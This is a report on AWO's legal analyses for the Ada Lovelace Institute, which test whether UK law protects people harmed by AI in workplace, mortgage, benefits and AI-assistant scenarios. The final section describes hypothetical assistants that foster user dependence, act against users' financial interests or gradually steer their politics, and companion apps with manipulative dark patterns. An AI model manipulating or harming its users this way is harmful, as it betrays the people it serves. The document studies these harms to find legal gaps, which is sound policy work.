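# AWO's legal analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute: does UK law protect people from AI harms?

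## What AWO was asked and how it tested the law

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada), a British data and AI research body, commissioned the law firm AWO to work out whether UK law would protect people harmed by AI. The UK has no general AI statute, so someone with a grievance against an AI system has to rely on laws that Parliament passed for other purposes. AWO took three imagined uses of AI: software that sets workplace shifts, a lender's check of a mortgage applicant's biometric data, and a chatbot that gives benefits advice. It asked the same five questions about each and rated the protection the law would give. Ada published the ratings in July 2023 and a second AWO analysis, on AI assistants, in December 2025.

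The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up Ada in early 2018 with partners that included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. The foundation still pays part of Ada's costs, according to its *AI and justice* (2026). Ada says its mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. It has no official powers, and it publishes research and presses ministers and regulators to act on it.

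Lawyers, policy specialists and data protection practitioners founded AWO in 2020, according to the Fair Tax Foundation's *AWO revealed as first law firm to achieve Fair Tax Mark*. The name is short for "All Watched Over", from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, as D&AD's *A.W.O* explains. Much of the firm's work is for people and groups who challenge how others use data, though it has also advised the data protection regulator. *Firm Profile*, which AWO supplied to the legal directory Chambers, lists the Cambridge Analytica litigation, cases against Google and Meta, and clients such as the union UNISON and the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

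AWO had already taken a public position on one of the laws at issue. Legal Action Group's *New data legislation will weaken our rights* cites an AWO paper of September 2022, updated in March 2023, on how the government's data bill would affect people's rights. In that paper, AWO estimated that resolving even a basic breach might take up to 20 months. The firm therefore began its work for Ada with deep knowledge of this area of law and a settled view of part of it. A firm that usually defends lenders or employers might have rated some of the protections slightly higher.

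### Five principles and the law beneath them

The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the analysis in response to the government's March 2023 policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (the white paper). The white paper set out five principles for the use of AI. Systems should be safe, secure and reliable. Organisations should be open about their use of AI and able to explain it. They should treat people fairly, and someone should be accountable for how a system behaves. The fifth principle, "contestability and redress", is that people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right.

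Ministers wanted existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, to apply these principles in their own fields. For instance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would apply them in finance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would apply them in medicines. A central team in government would watch for new risks and help the regulators.

The principles had no legal force. Matt Davies, who wrote *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute report that drew on AWO's work, pointed out that regulators would not be legally obliged to consider them, although the government had said it would consider a duty to "have regard" to them. Some regulators had warned ministers that they might "lack the statutory basis to consider the application of the principles". A regulator cannot fine a company for breaching a principle that is not in statute. Whether the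 principle of "contestability and redress" would help someone whom a lender had turned down therefore depended on existing law, and Ada wanted lawyers to test that law.

Some of the law is cross-cutting, meaning it applies in every sector. The UK GDPR, the general data protection law, governs the use of information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a lawful ground for using such information, has to tell people how it uses it, and has to assess the risks before any use that is likely to be high-risk. People can ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds on them and can sue over a breach of the law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces this law and can investigate, order changes and impose fines.

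The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination on nine grounds, including age, disability, race and sex. It covers both direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of one of these characteristics, and indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. AI can easily cause indirect discrimination. Campbell, in *Using AI to make or influence workplace decisions*, explains that most machine learning systems learn from the data people give them, so skewed data produces skewed results. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the regulator. The Act is limited in AI cases because a system that treats everyone equally badly does not breach it.

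The rest of the regulation is specific to particular sectors. In finance, the FCA writes detailed rules and has strong powers to enforce them, and customers can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Other fields have far less protection. Ada listed recruitment and employment, education, policing, the administration of benefits by central government, and retail as areas where no single regulator has clear overall oversight. In those areas, the UK GDPR and the Equality Act provide most of the protection, and the ICO and the EHRC have to police much of the economy between them. AWO thought this unrealistic. "They do not have sufficient powers, resources, or sources of information," it wrote of the two regulators, adding that they had not always used the powers they did have.

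The outline has changed little since. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, a December 2025 article on AWO's second analysis, notes that the UK still had no legislation aimed specifically at AI. Unlike the EU, the UK also does not ban any particular application of AI, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK*. In February 2026 Computer Weekly counted at least 13 UK regulators with some remit over AI and none devoted to it.

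### The instructions and the five questions

Ada gave AWO its three scenarios after the white paper and a revised data bill had come out. It asked for an overview of the safeguards that would protect people from harm in each scenario, or let them challenge a decision and obtain redress, such as compensation or a corrected decision. It told AWO to assume that the government would carry out the white paper's plans and that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (the 2023 data bill) as it then stood. The instructions and ratings given here come from a box and a table in Ada's report, not from AWO's own paper.

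AWO first examined whether the decision-maker had legal duties that applied before any harm occurred, whether those duties covered all the harms in the scenario, and whether they would rule out the tool altogether. For example, an employer who buys shift-setting software may have to assess how the software uses staff data and whether it disadvantages groups such as disabled workers. AWO gave little weight to guidance that was neither binding nor monitored.

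A legal duty may have no effect in practice, so the second question was whether a regulator would be likely to prevent the harm by enforcing those requirements. AWO considered what the regulator could find out, what powers and money it had, and how readily it used them. The FCA watches one sector closely and can receive "super-complaints" about problems that affect many consumers. The ICO has to divide its attention among everyone who handles personal data, including employers, shops, hospitals and ministries.

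AWO then asked whether, if prevention failed, the individual could find out about the harm and produce evidence of it. An applicant may know that a lender turned them down without knowing that software played a part. Even an applicant who knows about the software may be unable to show how it reached its result. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, likewise says in its *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) that people who are unaware that a decision involved AI cannot consider contesting it on that basis. The UK GDPR's transparency rights help somewhat, but as AWO read them, they do not require an organisation to explain an automated decision when it makes one.

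The fourth question was whether the person has a legal right to redress. Such rights often cover only part of a harm. A worker whose shifts get worse may have a claim under the Equality Act if the cause is her sex, but may have no claim if there was no discrimination.

Last, AWO asked whether individuals could practically enforce their rights. Someone who wants compensation for a breach of the UK GDPR has to bring a civil claim, which involves cost and delay. Complaining to an ombudsman is free and does not require a lawyer. Civil society groups told Ada at a workshop that underfunded courts and tribunals had backlogs that often put redress out of the public's reach.

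The answers depend on one another. The first two questions concern protection before the harm (ex ante), which is weak without both a legal duty and someone to enforce it. The other three concern protection after the harm (ex post). A worker who never learns that software cut her hours will not bring a claim. If she learns of it but has no legal right, she will lose, and if she has the right but cannot afford to go to court, she will probably give up. A good rating on one question therefore cannot make up for a bad rating on another, and an average of the five would mislead. In the mortgage case, AWO rated the right to redress good and the route to it practical, but the applicant's chances of discovering the harm poor.

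Alex Lawrence-Archer, an AWO solicitor and formerly chief operating officer of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, named much the same conditions when Ada's report came out. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes him as saying that people need "regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and realistic avenues" to enforce those rights. Each half of the system can still partly make up for weakness in the other. A strong regulator can stop a harmful tool before anyone needs to sue, and a company that expects to lose in court has a reason to take care beforehand. The weakest-link reading is most convincing where enforcement is poor, because the individual then has no other protection.

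### Article 22 and the bill that AWO had to assume

Article 22 of the UK GDPR bears directly on AI, and the 2023 data bill would have rewritten it. It barred organisations from making decisions about a person by machine alone if those decisions had legal effects or effects of similar weight, such as the refusal of a loan. The law firm Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* gives the old text with its exceptions. An organisation could make such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it and laid down safeguards, or if the person had given explicit consent. Where the organisation relied on a contract or consent, the person could still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

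The rule was narrow even then. Article 22 did not apply if a member of staff had a real say in the decision, however heavily that person relied on the software. Ada concluded from AWO's advice that existing safeguards might not protect people well enough in everyday situations such as applying for a loan. In a survey by Ada and the Alan Turing Institute, 59% of respondents said that clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with the technology.

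The government introduced its 2023 data bill on 8 March. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, argued that it would reduce paperwork for business, increase confidence in AI and boost the economy by £4.7 billion over ten years, according to Woodhouse and Conway's (2023) House of Commons Library briefing, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*. Clause 11 would have replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. In Ada's reading, this would have let organisations automate many more kinds of decision as long as they had safeguards, such as a way to contest the result, and would have lowered protection in practice. The bill would also have cut back the duty to assess high-risk uses of data in advance, which matters for AWO's first question.

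Opposition MPs criticised the change in committee. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023) records Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party objecting that organisations would no longer have to notify people of these decisions. In the bill's explanatory notes, notification was only a possible safeguard, to be used "where appropriate". Woodhouse and Conway report that the committee agreed to none of Labour's amendments on data protection.

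The bill never became law. It passed the Commons and reached the Lords in December 2023, but the prime minister then called an election for July 2024. The Welsh Parliament's record of the bill, *Legislative Consent*, shows that it had not completed its passage when the session ended on 24 May 2024. techUK's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls* (2024) attributes its failure to a dispute in the Lords over late amendments for the Department for Work and Pensions, which had nothing to do with Article 22.

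The next government brought back much of the content. The campaigners behind the Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* complained that the new bill rehashed many provisions of the old one. Parliament passed it as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and section 80 replaces Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.
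- Article 22B keeps a ban, with exceptions, for significant decisions that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. It also stops organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful ground for using data, to take significant decisions by machine alone.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that a machine takes alone using personal data. The organisation has to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
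- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and add detail to the safeguards.

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Public Law Project said in evidence on the bill that people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where special category data is involved. Article 22C only partly addresses Monaghan's worry about notification. It requires that people receive information about a decision but does not say when, though ministers can settle that if they wish.

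The new articles took full effect on 5 February 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026 keep the old safeguards in force for automated decisions that organisations took before that date. The ICO opened a consultation on revised guidance on 31 March 2026.

AWO assumed a bill that failed, but two and a half years later the law on automated decisions became roughly what that bill had proposed. Other parts of the law match the bill less closely. The 2025 Act kept the duty to carry out impact assessments before high-risk processing, so on AWO's first question the law is somewhat stronger than the version AWO was told to assume. The same regulations brought in powers for the regulator to demand a report from an organisation and to call people to interview, which partly addresses AWO's complaint that the ICO lacked sources of information. Since 19 June 2026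 organisations have also had new duties to handle complaints about their use of personal data. None of this changes the ICO's budget or the cost of going to court. Everything outside Article 22 still applies. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government technology office, reminds public bodies that all automated decisions must comply with wider data protection principles and with equality and administrative law.

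No statute has given the white paper's five principles legal force, so the assumption about the white paper has held in the most important respect here.

The assumed bill's effect on the ratings is harder to determine. Ada says in a box that AWO assumed the bill had passed, but in its recommendations Ada describes AWO's findings as being about "existing legislation". The table does not show which ratings depended on the bill. Most of the reasons in the table concern regulators' resources, the Equality Act, sectoral rules and the difficulty of suing. The bill hardly touched these, so most of the ratings probably did not depend on it.

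### Limits of the method

The Ada Lovelace Institute chose the three cases. Two come from employment and benefits, which its report treats as thinly regulated, and the third comes from finance, one of the most closely regulated sectors in the country. That is a sensible choice for showing how much protection varies between sectors, but the cases cannot represent the whole economy or be used to estimate what share of AI uses the law covers well.

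The ratings are one firm's judgements, expressed in words such as "limited", "medium", "poor" and "impractical". Ada's table has no key, so when one scenario gets "limited" and another "low" on the first question, a reader has to read the reasons beside them to see which is worse. Another team of lawyers could agree with AWO on every point of law and still choose different words, particularly on whether a regulator would be likely to act, because that requires predicting the regulator's behaviour. The reasons are more useful than the ratings because a reader can check them against the statutes.

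AWO has used the same approach elsewhere. Tennison describes how AWO examined three scenarios for the campaign group Connected by Data. In each, an algorithm affects people whose data it does not use, and one involves a police force's use of historical crime data. Invented cases are a good way to find gaps in the law because a lawyer can follow one person's problem through every statute that might help. But every such case assumes that the harm has happened or is about to. AWO did not try to measure how often shift software, lenders' checks or benefits chatbots harm anyone, so a gap it rated as severe could affect few people or many.

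## Workplace shifts and a biometric mortgage check

AWO came to nearly opposite conclusions about its two private-sector cases. A worker whose employer sets shifts with AI has some legal rights and little chance of using them. A mortgage applicant has stronger rights and a free ombudsman, but will struggle to discover that anything went wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute published these ratings:

| AWO's question | Shift-setting software | Biometric mortgage check |
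|---|---|---|
| Are there legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium |
| Could the person find out and prove it? | Low/medium | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical |

### The shift worker

The employer has to comply with the UK GDPR and the Equality Act before turning the software on. AWO rated these requirements "limited" because they don't cover some of the harms in the scenario and would not fundamentally prevent the employer from using the tool. The main gap appears to be ordinary working conditions, such as shifts that keep changing at short notice. The Employment Rights Act 2025 should close part of this gap by giving workers on zero-hours and low-hours contracts a right to reasonable notice of shifts, which the government plans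 to bring into force in 2027.

AWO thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm. The ICO and the EHRC would be responsible, but AWO considered them too weak and poorly informed to rely on. Neither has a routine way of learning how a particular warehouse or shop draws up its rota.

The worker's chances of finding out were low to medium. The Employment Rights Act 1996 helps a little because it entitles her to a statement of her pay, which can show that she earned less this month but not that software was the reason. She can also compare shifts with colleagues, whereas a mortgage applicant cannot easily compare outcomes with other applicants.

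AWO rated her right to redress as medium. She could bring a claim under the UK GDPR or the Equality Act for some of the harms, and an employee who loses her job may have a claim under the Employment Rights Act. None of these laws covers a general decline in working conditions.

AWO's analysis found that enforcing the rights was "impractical". A worker would have to bring a civil claim in court over a breach of the UK GDPR. Employment tribunals hear claims under the Equality Act and the Employment Rights Act, but the first depends on a protected characteristic, such as sex or disability, and the second on the worker's employment status.

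The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the transcript of a parliamentary evidence session, includes a real case of this kind. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. He found it very hard to identify any remedy short of going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. Unlike a worker who simply has worse shifts than last year, he had a discrimination claim that a public body was willing to fund.

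Article 22, the old restriction on solely automated decisions, protected workers less than its wording suggests. It had an exception for processing necessary for a contract, and the TUC (2023), the federation of British trade unions, expected employers to "routinely argue" that this covered employment contracts. Since February 2026 most employers have not needed that argument, because the 2025 Act lets them automate such decisions if they provide safeguards. The safeguards apply only to significant decisions, and one week's rota probably would not qualify.

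More recent academic work supports AWO's view of the workplace. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, draws on research by a team under the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl. The institute argues that reliance on AI distances managers from decisions they should control and understand, and that existing workplace rules leave the resulting harms "largely unaddressed". The brief sets out eight options for new regulation, so its purpose, like AWO's, was to look for gaps.

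### The mortgage applicant

Biometric data consists of measurements of the body, such as a person's face, voice or way of walking. In AWO's second case, a lender analyses such data in a mortgage application. The lender has to follow the FCA's rules as well as the UK GDPR and the Equality Act. AWO rated these requirements medium and thought that together they might prevent the lender from using the tool as described. It found no comparable obstacle to the shift software.

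AWO rated prevention by a regulator as medium too. It expected the FCA to be more effective than the ICO or the EHRC because the FCA has a narrower remit and stronger powers. Super-complaints may also alert the FCA to a harmful tool even if no single applicant understands what happened.

The applicant's right to redress was good because she could rely on the FCA's rules as well as data protection and equality law. Enforcing it was practical because the Financial Ombudsman Service is free. The Ada Lovelace Institute's table lists the service "with need for legal representation", but "with" is almost certainly a slip for "without". Elsewhere in the same report, the Institute describes such schemes as free to use and accessible, and a process that required a lawyer is unlikely to have been rated "practical".

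The two cases therefore differ more because of the institutions involved than because of the technology. A borrower can rely on the FCA's rules whatever her sex or race, and she risks no money by complaining. The worker has to frame her problem as discrimination, dismissal or misuse of data and then take it to a tribunal or court.

Even so, the mortgage applicant may never reach the ombudsman. AWO rated her chances of finding out about the harm and proving it "poor", the lowest rating in her case. Lenders refuse mortgages for many ordinary reasons, including income and credit history, so a refusal caused by a faulty reading of her face or voice would look much the same to her as any other. She could ask the lender for her data, but AWO thought the algorithm's logic would still be too opaque for her to identify the harm. She could complain to the ombudsman without knowing the cause, and the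 ombudsman could require the lender to hand over information, but she would have little reason to complain if she assumed her income was too low.

One remedy, proposed in a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026), is a "right to reasons" for anyone a lender turns down, whether a person, a machine or both made the decision. US law already requires creditors to give specific reasons. The post argues that such a duty informs the customer and also discourages discrimination, because lenders know they will have to explain themselves. The proposal would directly address AWO's "poor" rating and avoid disputes about whether a decision was solely automated. It would work less well if the lender did not understand why the software had marked an applicant down.

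In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people have a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

The applicant may have some extra protection because the lender uses biometric data. The 2025 Act keeps the stricter rule for solely automated decisions based on special category data, but biometric data falls into that category only when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. A lender that checks a face against a passport would be doing so, but one that analyses a voice for signs of unreliability might not be, even though many people would find that more intrusive.

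### Powers, money and information

AWO's doubts about the ICO and the EHRC covered their powers, resources and information, and their readiness to use the powers they had.

On 4 February 2026, Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that money was one of the EHRC's biggest problems. Its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory functions. She described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years, although she expected a small cost-of-living increase for the coming financial year. The EHRC had meanwhile taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting. By contrast, the communications regulator Ofcom told the committee the same day that it employed around 60 experts in AI and machine learning.

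Stephenson said that the issue with bias in AI was "less about powers" than about capacity, particularly under the Equality Act. If the EHRC spots a potentially discriminatory outcome, it can examine the data behind the system. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, said that the ICO had enough powers to intervene and would soon have more under the 2025 Act. On funding, he said only that the ICO could "always use more to do more" but worked within its budget.

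AWO and the EHRC agree about the EHRC's resources but disagree about powers, partly because AWO was writing two years before Parliament passed the 2025 Act. AWO's complaint about information is harder to answer. The EHRC can investigate a discriminatory outcome only after someone notices it, and AWO doubted that the people affected would be able to. The regulators also cannot keep a product off the market. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product, Stephenson and Malcolm both said no, although organisations have to consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data.

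Malcolm and AWO also differ on transparency. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that UK law sets the right standard and that companies need to do more to meet it. AWO considered the UK GDPR's transparency rights and still rated the mortgage applicant's chances of discovering the harm as poor. If AWO is right, better compliance with the current rules would not be enough.

Like AWO, the regulators had a stake in the answers they gave. The EHRC was arguing for more funding, and the ICO was defending its record. The budget figures are the most reliable part of this evidence, but they do not refute AWO's criticism that the regulators had left some of their powers unused, which more money alone might not change.

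### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's work on hiring is a partial test of AWO's view of employment. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automated tools. It found that many were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, and that most did not realise it.

Most of the employers believed that their software only supported human decisions. Typically, a tool scored each candidate, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who would go through to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes one tool that marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting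 them. The ICO treated those rejections as solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button. In the same recruitment round, the highest-scoring candidates could therefore get a real human assessment while the lowest-scoring were rejected on the tool's rating alone.

Employers who wrongly thought they were not making automated decisions had not put the legally required safeguards in place. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter also reports that most privacy notices were too vague. Candidates could usually see that an automated tool was involved, but employers often gave them only general information about it or referred them to another company's privacy policy. Many employers had not fully checked their results for bias. Some had not completed an impact assessment, and many of the assessments the ICO saw fell short of the legal minimum. However, many employers already had ordinary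 procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

These findings fit AWO's ratings for the shift worker fairly well. The law imposed duties in advance, and employers often failed to carry them out. Candidates knew about the software but not about its role in their rejection. A manager who approves a computer-generated rota without reading it would be acting much like the manager who accepted the red scores without question.

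The ICO does not regard automated filtering by a yes-or-no question, such as whether a candidate has the right to work in the UK, as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. By the same reasoning, shift software that follows a fixed rotation might fall outside the rules on automated decisions.

This evidence is limited because it concerns recruitment rather than setting shifts, and it covers employers' processes but not actual harm to candidates. The ICO stresses that its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. The employers volunteered and may well be more careful than others, in which case practice elsewhere could be worse. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, which found that 37% automated rejections entirely.

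The project also counts somewhat against AWO's pessimism about enforcement, because the ICO found the problem by approaching employers itself rather than waiting for a rejected candidate to complain. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be using automated decisions, and that all of them committed to act on its recommendations. In 2024, the ICO had audited providers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations.

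Lawyers noticed the ICO's report. *Recruitment Rewired* (Carter, 2026), a briefing for employers from the law firm Kingsley Napley, advises them to check whether their "human in the loop" has real authority and not to wait for a complaint or an investigation. However, the report named no employers, and the ICO relied on employers' cooperation for both its evidence and the improvements they promised. This is useful supervision of a practice that the ICO had chosen as a priority, but it does not show that the ICO would notice one employer's shift software.

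### People whose own data nobody used

The shift worker and the mortgage applicant have data protection rights because an organisation uses information about them. An algorithm can also harm people without using information about them. For example, a shop's software can reduce the hours available to staff by setting staffing levels from anonymised sales figures.

AWO's October 2023 analysis for Connected by Data addressed this problem. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) summarises the results. Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data and argues for new collective rights, but her account includes cases in which existing law already offers considerable protection.

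In the first scenario, London's Metropolitan Police uses software to decide where to send patrols, based on anonymised crime statistics. The software sends more officers to neighbourhoods with many recorded arrests, where a high proportion of residents belong to ethnic minorities, and more stops and searches follow. The police must consider the effect on equality, but could then lawfully carry on. Residents could ask a court to review the decision, usually within three months. They would need at least £20,000 to £30,000 and would receive no compensation even if they won. They might not know about the software, because the police can refuse freedom of information requests about where they send patrols.

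In another scenario, a social media company's software removes lawful posts, including LGBTQ+ content and posts in languages other than English. The person who wrote a post can appeal, but people who would have liked to read it have no such right and will probably never know it existed. AWO thought the Online Safety Act, then still a bill, would do relatively little to stop platforms from removing too much.

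The third scenario is closer to the mortgage case. A train company uses anonymised data to raise fares when demand is high. If its prices became systematically excessive, one passenger could bring a claim at the Competition Appeal Tribunal on behalf of everyone affected, except those who opted out. Because damages can be very large, outside investors often pay the initial costs. AWO therefore considered legal action practical. The difficulty is again in discovering the harm, since individual passengers are unlikely to know what the normal fare should have been.

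Tennison recommends that organisations consult the communities their systems affect when they assess the risks, and that groups be able to seek redress together for harms too small for one person to pursue. She also discusses the legal scholar Asaf Lubin's warning that collective rights could let a majority override a minority within the same community. She accepts that any new law would have to deal with such conflicts, but points out that the aim is usually to help minorities whom a system serves badly. The rail case suggests that group claims can work where everyone has lost money in the same way. It is less obvious who could speak for residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood, who may disagree about whether they want fewer patrols.

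## A benefits chatbot and four AI assistants

In AWO's third case from 2023, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, offers a chatbot that advises people applying for benefits. The chatbot runs on a foundation model, the kind of large, general-purpose AI model behind ChatGPT. It generates each answer afresh, so its advice can be fluent but wrong. AWO found little in the law to prevent this, but a fairly accessible route to compensation. When it looked at AI assistants in 2025, it struggled to find even a route to compensation, partly because people choose most of these tools themselves and have no employer, lender or department to hold responsible.

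### The benefits chatbot

AWO gave a low rating to the legal requirements that apply in advance. The UK GDPR probably does not rule out the chatbot, and the extra guidance on how public bodies should use AI is not binding, so a department could ignore it without breaking the law. According to the table in the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, nobody monitors whether public bodies follow the guidance. Elsewhere in the report, Ada points out that public services must also meet the standards of human rights and administrative law and the Public Sector Equality Duty, which makes them consider how their policies affect different groups. None of these appear in the table. They would probably be more useful to a campaign group challenging the whole chatbot in court than to one applicant who got a bad answer.

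AWO thought a regulator was very unlikely to prevent the harm, the lowest rating it gave on this question in any of the three cases. Only the ICO could step in, and AWO considered its approach to public bodies light-touch. A department that expects mild treatment has less reason to spend money on compliance. The ICO's remit also fits the problem poorly, because a chatbot that wrongly tells a carer she cannot claim an allowance may still have handled her personal data properly.

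The ICO has looked at the benefits system. According to the closure record of one inquiry, it questioned technology suppliers and then local authorities, and made enquiries with the DWP, partly to establish where Article 22 applied. But the inquiry was about data protection, not whether claimants received accurate advice.

The applicant's chances of finding out were poor. She would depend on non-binding guidance and on the UK GDPR's transparency rights, which give no right to an immediate explanation. Benefits law also entitles claimants to a written explanation of any decision that carries a right of appeal, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains. This helps someone who applies and is refused, but someone who is told by the chatbot that she doesn't qualify and never applies will get no decision letter and have nothing to appeal.

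AWO rated the right to redress as medium. Besides her rights under the UK GDPR, the applicant can appeal against a benefit decision or ask for compensation under the DWP's maladministration scheme. The scheme is voluntary and may not fully cover losses that follow from the original mistake. For example, it might cover missed benefit payments but not the interest on a loan she took out to pay the rent.

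AWO considered these rights practical to enforce because she could appeal against the outcome of the scheme and then turn to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, all without going to court. However, this route is less direct than the mortgage applicant's route to the Financial Ombudsman Service, because people have to go through an MP to complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman about a government department. Rob Behrens, then the Parliamentary Ombudsman, told MPs in evidence published by the UK Parliament that he was one of the few ombudsmen in the world whom citizens could not approach directly about government departments.

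### What AI the department uses

The DWP told Parliament in a written answer that it uses AI for "administrative or repeatable tasks" so that staff can spend more time with claimants. It also set up a "Lighthouse Programme" to test generative AI. GB News' *DWP warning* reports that the department uses machine learning to identify vulnerable people who need support quickly, and automated systems to detect fraud and error. It also describes plans to use AI in jobcentres to provide information about jobs and skills. The jobcentre plan is the closest to AWO's chatbot, since the other tools mainly help staff or check claims.

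Outsiders know little about how these systems perform. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* says the department had promised to publish an analysis of bias in its automated systems, but its 2023-24 report described the technology and its safeguards only in general terms. According to Computer Weekly, Big Brother Watch, one of AWO's clients, said the department either withheld its data protection impact assessments or published them with heavy redactions. If specialist organisations cannot find out what data a system uses, an individual claimant probably can't either, which supports AWO's "poor" rating.

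### Four assistants that go wrong

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation* on 1 December 2025, together with AWO's legal analysis. Julia Smakman and Harry Farmer of the institute commissioned the analysis, and Alex Lawrence-Archer and Lucie Audibert carried it out, according to a post by AWO. The analysis covers the law of England and Wales and was part of a wider project on AI assistants, which also drew on expert interviews and research with the public. The institute describes the project in *How can (A)I help?*.

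Ada's term for these systems is "Advanced AI Assistants". The law firm Wiggin quotes the definition in Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*: they are apps or integrations that run on foundation models, converse fluently, can adapt closely to each user and "adopt particular human-like roles", such as therapist, lawyer or friend. Smakman set out the four scenarios in her article for Tech Policy Press:

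- A wellbeing assistant seems emotionally attuned to its user but misses signs of worsening mental health and never directs them to professional help. The user suffers psychological harm, becomes dependent on the assistant and withdraws from other people.
- A personal assistant manages someone's purchases and investments but makes decisions that are not in their best financial interests. They lose money and some of their control over what they buy.
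- A legal-advice assistant, linked to a legal centre, helps people who receive legal aid to draft responses in housing or benefits claims. The advice is wrong, and they lose income or entitlements.
- A companion talks with its user about many subjects, including politics. It gradually reinforces one ideology, and the user's views become more intolerant.

Smakman mentions real events similar to some of these scenarios. UK lawyers had cited cases that AI invented, and in October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned voters that chatbots' advice on candidates was "unreliable and clearly biased". Both events differ somewhat from what AWO examined. The lawyers were professionals who answer to a court and a regulator, and one piece of biased voting advice is different from a slow change in someone's politics.

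The evidence about how companies design companions is more direct. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin analysed five of the most popular companion apps and counted 276 "dark patterns", design features that manipulate users, and 171 instances of the software presenting itself as human-like. These figures don't measure what happened to users, but they make dependence a plausible result.

### Where the law fell short

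AWO had no AI statute to apply, so it used data protection law, consumer law and the rules of particular sectors, such as legal services. Many of the stronger rules apply only if a threshold is met. An assistant counts as a medical device, for instance, only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

Suppose two companies sell apps that use the same model and hold the same conversations. One company says its app treats depression, which makes it a medical device that has to meet device safety rules. The other advertises "wellbeing or emotional support", which probably keeps its app outside the definition of a medical device. Both apps could miss the same signs that a user is in danger, but only the first company would have had to follow those rules. Without the definition, every meditation app might need to go through medical regulation, but it also gives companies a reason to describe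 their products modestly even when people use them as therapists.

A user who wants to bring a claim needs evidence. The UK GDPR entitles them to general information about how a company uses their data, but not to an account of how the assistant operated in their particular case. They may have a copy of the conversation, but it would not show why the assistant recommended one investment over another or whether the company earned a commission.

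Many claims also require proof that the developer fell below a "standard of care", the level of caution the law expects. Nobody has yet defined it clearly for assistants. Foundation models sometimes "hallucinate", producing false information that sounds plausible. If the legal-advice assistant cites a housing benefit rule that doesn't exist, a court would have to decide whether a careful developer could have prevented the error, and the developer could argue that no company has eliminated the problem. Judges can settle such questions over time, but only if someone can afford to bring the first cases.

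A user's trust in an assistant can weaken their case if they sue over a mistake. Smakman argues that companies design assistants to encourage this trust, and that people who come to rely on an assistant stop checking what it tells them. They may never notice a mistake. If they do notice and sue, a court may expect them to have taken opportunities to limit their loss.

The law does not clearly cover some of the harms. English negligence law generally compensates people for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for distress or loneliness, so a user who has withdrawn from friends but has no such illness would struggle to claim. The law also offers no clear remedy to someone whose opinions an assistant has influenced.

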